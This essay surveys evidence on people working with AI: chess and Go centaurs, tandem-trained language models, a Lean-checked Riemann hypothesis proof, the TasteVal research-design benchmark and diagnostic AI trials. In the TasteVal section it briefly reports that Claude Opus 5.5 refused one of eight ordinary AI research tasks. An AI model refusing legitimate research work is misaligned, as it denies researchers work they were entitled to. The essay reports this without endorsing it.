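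Language models show a similar pattern. In *Tandem* (2026), a large model guides a smaller one through a problem. In the smallest pair described, the small model scored 59.9 per cent alone and 67.1 per cent with guidance, while the large model scored 82.1 per cent alone. In the terms used for people and AI, that is augmentation of about 7 points over the small model and synergy of −15 points relative to the large one. Pairs with a moderate gap in ability worked best, because models that were too similar had little to add to each other.

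Part of the gain behind the near-ideal score came from the manager's foresight about the opponent's replies, which no adviser can have. With the same foresight, a team of two ordinary engines might also have gained a lot. The experiment did not test such a team, so it does not establish that Maia's human style was what helped.

### From Maia to a real strategist

No people took part, and Maia is a rough substitute for a human player. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used about 884,000 positions from fast online games to test several programs that predict human moves. The original Maia family predicted 51.6 per cent of the moves that people played, and the newest, Maia-3, predicted 57.1 per cent. A perfect score is impossible because two people with the same rating often choose different moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether Maia kept some known human habits while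 playing in a team. It gave check, captured and castled more often than Leela, but it did not share the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

Even a better imitation would leave out the freestyle players' habit of testing a doubtful move before choosing, because the simulated manager had two finished recommendations and no way to investigate either. The results may therefore understate what a person can do with time and a way to check the advice.

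But the trained manager had advantages that no strategist has. Its partners never changed, whereas a company that learns the habits of one AI system may find it replaced by a different version a few months later. The manager also had thousands of finished games and the results of both choices in each disagreement. An official whose two AI systems disagree about licensing chip exports will see the result of only one policy.

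Research on real teams is scarce even in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed 84 groups of recent studies, of which seven evaluated synergy between people and AI. None of the seven involved a language model.

### Engines built for weaker partners

If a person cannot learn enough about the machine, developers can instead build a machine that takes the person's skill into account. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) did this for two kinds of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners may not consult. In "hand and brain", which is popular with human players, the brain names a type of piece and the hand chooses a move with it. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often passes over the best move for one that suits a weaker hand.

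The weak partner was a version of Maia at a rating of 1,100, around the bottom fifth of players on the website Lichess. Hamade and colleagues designed three strong partners for it:

- Tree searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations.
- Expector considers who might make each of the next two moves and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its partner might make with each piece.
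- Attuned is a copy of Leela with extra training on 10,000 games played by mixed teams.

Each played with Maia against a team of ordinary Leela and Maia. The scores below are percentages.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 55–57 | 14 |
| Attuned | 55 | 55–56 | 4.5–12.5 |
| Maia itself | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

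All three designs lost heavily to Leela on their own and beat it when each side had a weak partner. Being weak or similar to the partner was not enough, as the last row shows. In the tag-team games, Expector played slightly worse than Leela on its own moves but more than made up for it on its partner's. Its own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, against 1.16 for Leela's, while its partner's moves lost 3.37 points, against 4.21 for Leela's partner.

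Some of this advantage came from exploiting the opposing team's weak player. A version of Expector that only set traps for that player scored 62.5 per cent, and a version that only tried to help its own partner scored 57 per cent. In hand and brain, Tree had the best result even though its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average. So the engines helped their partners less than these scores suggest, although the version of Expector that only tried to help still won overall.

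Some of the engines also did worse with partners they weren't built for. When Hamade and colleagues paired engines built for the 1,100-rated Maia with a partner rated 1,900, some of them lost to Leela's team. Tree fell to 41.5 per cent in the tag-team games and Attuned to 37.5 per cent in hand and brain. Engines built for the stronger partner always coped with the weaker one, possibly because they took fewer risks in the hope of a mistake. Expector and Attuned both scored 44 per cent when their partner was a weakened Stockfish, which plays about as well as the 1,100-rated Maia but very differently. An AI adviser built for the typical executive might likewise suit some of its clients badly. Differences between individual players of the same level were less of a problem. When the partners were models of 23 particular players, Expector used only a generic model of each player's level and still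 beat Leela's team with 18 of them.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players play hand and brain with a Maia rated 1,500, without telling them how strong it was. Before every move, the players chose whether to be the hand or the brain. Many became the hand when there were too many options, so that the AI would narrow them down, and the brain when they wanted to limit the damage it could do. One changed approach for the rest of the game after an early AI move lost a knight, and another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. These players had a few practice positions and one game in which to judge their partner, while the trained manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment had thousands of games.

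Moves made just after a change of role were worse, with an expected loss about 29 per cent higher than on other turns. Switching may have distracted the players, or they may have switched when they were already confused. The teams won 13 of their 21 games against opponents close to the human player's rating, but Maia never played those opponents alone, so the result can't show whether there was synergy.

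### Training language models to work with weaker ones

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) later applied the tag-team idea to language models. A stronger and a weaker model wrote solutions to school maths problems together, with a coin toss determining which model wrote each word. Only the stronger model learned, and only from solutions that reached the right answer. It initially used a special notation that the weaker model had not learned, but within 20 rounds of training its use of the notation fell from 99 per cent to zero. It still solved more problems on its own than the weaker model did.

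In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied tandem training to competition maths. The weaker partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training. When the two models took turns at steps of the reasoning, the stronger one kept 94.3 per cent of its solo score after ordinary training and 99.8 per cent after tandem training. The tandem-trained model did about as well alone as the ordinarily trained one. This is an easier case than a person working with an AI, since the two models began as identical copies and a program could check every answer. Jiao and colleagues also caution that the weaker model may not have understood the reasoning even when a handoff succeeded, because the stronger one may have corrected its errors afterwards.

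The machine could also teach the person before the decision. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, the program on which Leela is based, and selected those missing from human games. Four elite grandmasters studied examples and then did better on positions involving those concepts. They made these later choices without the machine, so they did not have to decide when to trust it.

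## Go, mathematics and AI research: human direction of stronger systems

Some AI safety writers see chess as an example of a sequence that different fields go through at different times. At first, people do better than machines. A "cyborg period" follows, in which people and machines together do better than either alone. In the final AI period, the human contribution is negligible or negative.

It is hard to tell when such a period has ended, because a person who just copies the machine does about as well as the machine. One reader of the account suggested a more practical test, which is whether the money spent on the person would improve the result more if it were spent on computing power. This test is stricter than synergy, because a person who adds a little may still cost more than hardware that adds the same amount.

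### Was there ever a centaur period in Go?

Gwern estimated that centaurs lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. That year presumably started in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo lost the one game after misjudging a position, and Gwern allowed that a champion working with it might have caught such mistakes. In May 2017 a newer version, Master, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. DeepMind estimated that the version that had played Lee would need about three extra stones on the board at the start for an even game against Master. Gwern thought that a human partner would by then have been a liability.

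The closest thing to a test came during AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. Two leading professionals, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, played each other, each alternating moves with his own copy of AlphaGo. According to CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017), the partners could not discuss their plans. After about 30 stones, AlphaGo began to play moves that broke with Go tradition, and both professionals slowed down to work out what their partners were doing. Lian used his full hour of thinking time, but his team won. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) says the partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other.

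This game provides almost no evidence about synergy, because both teams had a human member and neither faced AlphaGo playing alone. The professionals also had to make half of their team's moves, whereas a centaur can leave every move to the machine. Google (2017) quoted David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying that the day "wasn't really about winning or losing". The one clear override came after move 198, when Gu's AlphaGo proposed resigning and Gu refused. The team lost 22 moves later, so AlphaGo had probably judged the position correctly, though Gu lost nothing by playing on.

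Five other professionals played AlphaGo that afternoon, consulting each other on moves, and lost, but they had no AI to help them. DeepMind (2017) then announced that AlphaGo would play no more matches.

The start and end of Gwern's year are therefore both inferred. Nobody paired a champion with the 2016 program, so there may never have been a joint advantage. Nobody compared Master playing alone with a champion who could choose freely between Master's moves and their own, either. The inference about Master is still a good one, because overriding a much stronger program probably helps as rarely in Go as in chess.

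Later evidence supports this. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match this year in which Shin, the strongest professional, had a two-stone head start and extra time against the program KataGo. He won 2–1, but nobody expected an even contest without the handicap. Strong programs still have some weaknesses. Scientific American reported that a program built to exploit KataGo's weaknesses beat an updated version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games. A human partner who knew about such a weakness might save an occasional game, but probably not many against ordinary opponents.

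People have gained more from studying with Go programs than from advising them, so most of the augmentation happens before the game starts. Gu said after the paired game that it would give players new ideas, and the organisers of Shin's match wanted to show how much people had learned from AI.

### Who did what in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, an expert's direction still seemed to matter in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, has described how they divided the work. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to handle. One of those proofs relies on a feature called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified problem,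 and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real one.

From there Claude supplied much of what was missing. For example, it proposed how long a chain of constructions called theta lifts had to be to imitate multiplicity. Alpöge admits that he had little mastery of this part of number theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So choosing the approach was the human role that lasted longest in the project, and Alpöge was no longer the stronger partner by the time the approach succeeded.

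Alpöge's guidance may also have made the proof longer than it needed to be. He suspects that he built some odd choices into the argument, and he expected shorter proofs to follow. The original had about 17 million lines of computer code, and five days later somebody posted a version with 76,000.

Nobody knows whether Claude would have found a proof without Alpöge, because nobody made a comparable attempt with the same model and no expert. An earlier project gives a rough comparison. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised an important bound connected with the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, an employee who was not a mathematician ran that session, mostly by telling Claude to keep going, and about 650 approaches failed before one worked. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a full proof. Alpöge's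 involvement may explain the difference between August and November, but the model may also have improved.

For many other problems, people no longer had to guide the approach. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a comparison by the *Quanta Magazine* journalist Konstantin Kakaes. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt. People still had to decide which problems to try and which results to publish. Alpöge praised OpenAI's staff for their taste in these choices, and said that some of their results had helped him see what was now possible.

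### Why people can accept a proof they cannot read

Alpöge's written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, far too long for anyone to check by hand. He released it only in Lean, where a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not its author understood it.

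Somebody still has to check a few things around the proof. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem it is supposed to prove?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do nearly all of this checking. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files and finding that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel also found no errors. Only Buzzard's question about meaning needs a mathematician's judgment, and answering it requires reading five short theorems and the definitions behind them rather than 17 million lines.

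A second attempt had no such check. On the day of Alpöge's release, a 940-page draft proof by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, also appeared, written in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, but if they had found none, that would not have shown the draft was correct.

Mathematicians can accept a proof without understanding it. Rubinstein is using three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The second draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but it may take them years to learn what else its ideas are good for.

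Software could check part of a strategic argument in the same way. In the example of the luxury manufacturer, it could confirm that a coordinated plan worth 3 + 4 beats separate plans worth 3 + 3, but not that making luxury goods in small batches adds 4, because that depends on customers and costs. Strategists often disagree about premises like this one, whereas mathematicians mostly agree about their axioms.

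Buzzard's question about meaning would also be much harder to answer. An official who wanted a checker for chip export policy would first have to turn "technologically superior" into a precise statement, with a date and a measure. By then the official would have done most of the framing, and colleagues could still reject the statement without making a logical mistake.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

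Most questions in AI research can't be settled by a proof checker, but they can often be tested quickly. Many people expected that choosing what to test would remain a human strength. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) noted in April that some AI optimists and some critics considered taste a human trait that nobody could teach a machine. The article was mainly about aesthetic taste, whereas researchers use the word for picking worthwhile problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

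*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and AI models design and interpret experiments once the problem has been chosen. A "Researcher", either a person or an AI model, described experiments in words. A "Coder" wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The Coder was always the model Claude Opus 4.8, so the Researcher's programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in total.

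The eight tasks included choosing data to train a language model, adjusting a trained model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot train on them, but they published one task they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts other text in those languages.

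The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it

If an expert's final score took the full 40 hours and a model matched it in 20, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it used experiments more than twice as efficiently as the best expert attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, largely because results varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25.

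The best models' multiplier doubled about every three months from December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing they took, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no such acceleration.

The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal compares people alone with AI alone and cannot show that human direction adds nothing. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A human partner could make sure it did, but a better prompt might too.

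A human partner would also have to justify the expense. An average attempt cost $9,123 with an expert, including salary, and $282 with Opus 5.5, so a laboratory could run the model about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt. Letting the model think longer may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent and costs rose by 53 per cent, although the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

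### How much of this is strategic judgment

The tasks resemble strategy in that the Researcher has a limited budget, does not know what will work, and has to decide when to give up on an idea. But it had advantages that a firm entering a new market lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn had already spent about 30 hours framing each task. They had decided what counted as success and made it quick to measure, usually in under ten minutes. There were no rivals, and each model could start again from the beginning, normally six times per task.

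In one variation, the researchers withheld part of the framing on four tasks by not telling the model how they would score its work. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model, since the experts had known the scoring method. Opus 5.0 usually built its own test from public data that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained. It therefore did a small part of the framing without help, by deciding what a good result would look like.

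Neither the AI's experiments nor the experts' were very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. About 92 per cent of them used or combined known methods, and the rest modified one. Few strategists invent a new kind of strategy, so the AI's lack of originality is a weak reason for keeping people in charge of choosing experiments.

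People may still be better than AI at choosing which problem to work on. Anthropic's TASTE test asks models which is better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. People therefore still had a lead on this test in August 2026, but it measures agreement with people, so if the researchers share a bias, a model with better judgment would lose marks for not sharing it. Nobody has yet carried out both proposals in each pair to see which was more useful.

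TasteVal is therefore strong evidence against having only people choose the next experiment when there is a reliable score. It is much weaker evidence about choosing a research programme, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the choice of problems.

### Programming's "centaur phase"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the chess comparison to programming early in 2026. "We're already in our centaur phase for software," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*. He thought demand for software engineers might even rise during this phase, but that the phase might be "very brief". Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* reported in February 2026 that the frenzy over AI agents was still largely confined to software engineering.

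Amodei says that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a machine's moves could beat the machine, but no longer can. The evidence supports this only for fast games. He also runs a company that sells programming tools, so he has an interest in people believing him. Still, TasteVal gives his forecast some support, because by October an AI was writing all the experimental code, for the human experts as well as for the models.

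The tasks in those experiments had a clear description and a score. Much commercial software starts with a customer who isn't sure what they need, and a programmer may spend weeks finding out. If programmers still do that work after AI takes over writing code, their job will look more like Sako's description of strategy, in which somebody has to frame the problem before anyone can solve it. Chess players never had to frame the problem for their engines, so the length of the centaur period in chess is a poor guide to how long AI will take to learn to do it.

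## Medical diagnosis: doctors with AI compared with AI alone

Doctors have to frame problems too, because patients usually arrive with symptoms and worries rather than a well-posed question. Most trials of diagnostic AI skip this step and start from a written case. This makes the task narrower than strategy, but it lets researchers score a doctor, an AI, and a doctor using the AI on the same cases, which few studies of AI advice do.

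### A strong model that barely helped

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, report a randomised trial from late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use Google and ordinary medical references, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

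For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested what to do next. The markers did not know who had written each answer. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for doctors without it, a gap that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent. Augmentation was therefore about 2 points and synergy about −16.

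A doctor who had copied GPT-4's best answers would have scored about 92. So the doctors either never saw answers that good or saw them and did not use them, and we cannot tell which from the scores. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may be the reason. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors wrote theirs without training. Doctors who already used such models more than once a month gained about 5 points from GPT-4, and the others gained nothing. That fits the explanation, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

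The marking may also have favoured GPT-4. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 of the 19 points, while the evidence for and against the three candidate diagnoses earned up to 12. Doctors spent about nine minutes on each case, and someone in a hurry may leave out findings that a model would list. GPT-4's score comes from only 18 answers, three per case, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its lead over doctors working without it runs from 2 to 30 percentage points.

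### Who gives an opinion first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a better way for doctors to work with AI, using the same cases and marking scheme. Seventy doctors used a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. A facilitator first showed them how to paste in the whole case, so they did not have to write their own prompts. One group could read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then gave the AI both the case and their answer. The AI returned its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, with criticisms of both analyses. The doctors could then revise their answers.

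Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent. Those who answered before seeing it averaged 75 on their own, which served as the baseline, and 82 afterwards. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The doctors therefore gained 7 to 10 points from the AI, far more than in the earlier trial, and came close to the AI's score but did not pass it.

The new interface is a plausible reason for the larger gain, but this can't be confirmed because the trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot. The doctors were also more familiar with AI than those in Goh's trial a year earlier. At least a third of each group used it frequently, compared with 16 per cent in Goh's trial. The group that answered first also got a second look at every case, which might have improved some answers even without AI.

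The order made no clear difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion was not very independent. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggest that the answer influenced it anyway. A second opinion influenced in this way is less likely to correct the doctor's mistakes. It would be better to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has finished, and an executive who wants an independent assessment of a favourite plan should probably do the same.

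After reading the second opinion, doctors improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Revising helped on average, but the average doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, doctors who had trained in AI literacy still followed a model's mistakes. Sánchez treats these results as early signals because they come from single or limited studies, but they suggest that training could help doctors get more out of an AI without helping them notice its errors.

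### Microsoft's comparison in *Science*

On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a comparison between doctors and a newer system, MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI announced the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In MAI-DxO, several AI agents discuss a case much as a panel of doctors would, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

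*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which was more demanding than Goh's. The diagnostician starts with a little information, decides which questions to ask and tests to order, and chooses when to commit to a diagnosis. In Goh's trial, doctors had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case before GPT-4 saw it.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

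The system's advantage depends a good deal on the conditions the doctors work under. In the 2025 version, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 generalists had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. They scored 19.9 per cent against the system's 85, the basis for Microsoft's claim that its system was four times better. When doctors could look things up, the advantage fell to a little over two to one.

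Generalists would also refer many of these patients to a specialist. But specialists working alone also have trouble with hard cases. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared 22 gastroenterologists with several models on 67 difficult cases of stomach and bowel symptoms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, suggested 76 per cent of the useful diagnoses, and the gastroenterologists suggested 46 per cent when they could use search engines or other traditional resources. A team of specialists might do much better, but Microsoft did not test one. The gap between models and doctors varies with the test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of emergency cases and physicians in 55 per cent.

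Microsoft reported results for MAI-DxO and for individual physicians, but not for physicians using MAI-DxO. The results therefore show which did better alone, but can't be used to measure augmentation or synergy. The scores below are percentages, and they can be compared within a row but not between rows because the cases and marking schemes differ.

| Study | Doctor without AI | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
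|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75 | 85 | 87–90 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion second | 75 | 82 | 87–90 |
| Microsoft AI, very hard cases | 36 | No result | 83 |
| Microsoft AI, emergency cases | 47 | No result | 80 |

Microsoft's next study may not fill the gap. The company plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently.

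That study should at least involve real patients, who forget symptoms, leave out embarrassing ones and may have two illnesses at once. In a simulated case, somebody has already found the diagnosis, and a needless test or a delay harms nobody. The simulation also stopped at the diagnosis, so it does not show whether patients would have received better treatment or recovered more often.

Success on past cases has been a poor guide before. Sánchez describes a system that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers tested it and found that it would rate a randomly chosen patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it only 63 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50.

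### Results from other fields

The diagnosis trials fit a pattern found in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. When the human was better than the AI, the two together did better than the human alone, but when the AI was better, as in the diagnosis trials, they did worse than the AI alone.

Teams did not do detectably better when the AI explained its answer or stated how confident it was, although these were among the remedies researchers had studied most. The kind of task did matter. Synergy was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 could be due to chance, but the difference between the two figures probably isn't. Drafting a list of strategic options is closer to creating something, while choosing among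 them is closer to the tasks on which teams did badly.

More than 95 per cent of the teams left the final decision to the human, so the meta-analysis mostly covers people who receive advice and may reject it. It also excludes tasks that either a human or an AI cannot do alone. Colonoscopy is one, since a doctor has to guide the instrument while software marks possible growths on the screen. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8 per cent of patients with this software, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. The average may therefore omit some of the best opportunities for teamwork.

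The 2026 follow-up on generative AI was no more encouraging, but in September Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offered a more hopeful reading of the original data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They checked whether participants in the same 74 papers had a chance to learn when to trust the AI, and found that most did not. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and participants never found out which answers were right.

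Ten of the papers included conditions in which people received feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing until people have seen some of it turn out to be wrong.

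None of the experiments compared participants who received feedback with participants who did not, so something else about those studies may explain the result. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that recorded every decision, and found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals. That would bring a team up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people have to recognise the cases it gets wrong, and in the chess simulations the trained manager could not do this once one partner was much stronger.

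Doctors get feedback from biopsies and follow-up visits, though a misdiagnosed patient may go to another hospital, and the first doctor may never learn of the error. Berger and colleagues add that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. The feedback strategists get is almost always late or noisy, so they have less chance than doctors to learn when to trust an AI.

### Giving the doctor and the AI different work

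Vaccaro and colleagues suggest letting the AI do only the parts of a task that it is clearly better at. In medicine, this means the doctor and the AI handle different cases or different steps instead of both judging the same one.

Suppose the AI keeps a share s of the cases and passes on the rest. If the doctor gets a fraction h of those right and the AI would have got a fraction a right, the gain over using the AI for everything is

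(1 − s) × (h − a)

For example, suppose an AI would get 80 of 100 cases right. It is confident about 60 of them and gets 57 of those right, but it would get only 23 of the other 40. If it hands those 40 to a doctor who gets 28 right, the total rises to 85, a gain of 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.575) = 0.05, but if the doctor gets only 20 right, the total falls to 77. The doctor can be less accurate than the AI overall and still raise the total, as long as they are more accurate on the cases it hands over. They also cannot overturn any of the AI's 57 right answers, which was the main danger in the override calculation for chess.

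This requires the AI to identify which cases it is likely to get wrong. The patients it confidently misdiagnoses most need a doctor, but it won't refer them to one.

Breast screening provides the best evidence, although it only partly separates the roles of doctor and AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's programme. In the MASAI trial, an AI rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read the riskiest. Sánchez reports the results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and the reading work fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also had no AI-alone group, so it shows that radiologists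 can read much less without finding fewer cancers, but not whether they could stop reading.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, separates the steps more fully. An AI examines the eye images and decides who should see a specialist, and no specialist checks its decision at the time. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, it caught 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the AI would refer 87 of them along with 84 people without it. Specialists would see 171 patients instead of 1,000, and 13 people with the disease would not be referred. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of the 1,000 would otherwise have had an eye examination.

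There is little other direct evidence. Three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, and the confidence interval for their synergy runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

In another arrangement, the doctor and the AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines them. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* used 2,133 cases and more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and found that groups with both physicians and AI models were the most accurate. A rule could, for example, give a diagnosis one point for each first place on a list and half a point for each second place. If an AI ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while two doctors rank the clot first and pneumonia second, the clot wins by 2.5 points to 2.

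Berger and colleagues consider synergy well documented when independent judgments are combined this way. Combining them works because doctors and AI tend to make different mistakes, and nobody has to decide when to override the AI. But the method requires answers that can be counted or averaged. Strategic plans rarely can be, since a company that is unsure about a merger cannot get half the benefits by carrying out half of it.

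Dividing the work may also affect doctors' own skills. One study that Sánchez reviews compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Other things may have changed in the meantime, so this is weak evidence that AI made the doctors less skilled. If it did, the loss of skill could matter most under role separation, because doctors would get little practice on ordinary cases but still have to handle the difficult ones.

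### Decisions that belong to the patient

After making the right diagnosis, a doctor still has to decide what to do about it, and researchers have tested AI on these decisions too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five cases with or without GPT-4. A group of experts had agreed in advance on how to score the answers. The scores measure how closely a decision matches expert opinion about the patient in the case, not what a different patient with the same illness would want.

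Two patients can have the same diagnosis and the same forecasts and still have good reasons to choose differently. Suppose that a slow-growing cancer leaves 90 per cent of patients alive after five years if they have surgery and 85 per cent if doctors only monitor it. Surgery causes lasting incontinence in 30 per cent of patients, and monitoring leads to it in 5 per cent. Let w be how bad a patient considers incontinence, on a scale where 0 is no harm and 1 is as bad as dying within five years. If the harms simply add up, surgery is the better choice when

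0.05 > 0.25 × w

which means when w is below 0.2. A patient who puts w at 0.1 should have the operation, and one who puts it at 0.3 should not. A better AI could improve all four forecasts, which would move the threshold, but it could not find w by studying the tumour.

AI could ask patients about their w, but people often do not know it until somebody helps them think about it. Sánchez suggests that clinicians can draw out preferences that patients have not put into words, while AI works only with what someone has recorded. Sánchez labels this a hypothesis, and patients may not always be franker with a doctor than with a machine. Even if AI turns out to be better at this conversation, w still has to come from the patient.

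In strategic advice too, the value judgments belong to the clients, which slightly changes the proposal to leave those judgments to people. A doctor whose diagnoses are worse than an AI's cannot justify continuing to diagnose by saying that value judgments need a human, because those judgments were always the patient's. The same applies to a consultant or a policy adviser. If an AI assesses a market better than the consultant does, the board still has to decide how much risk to take.

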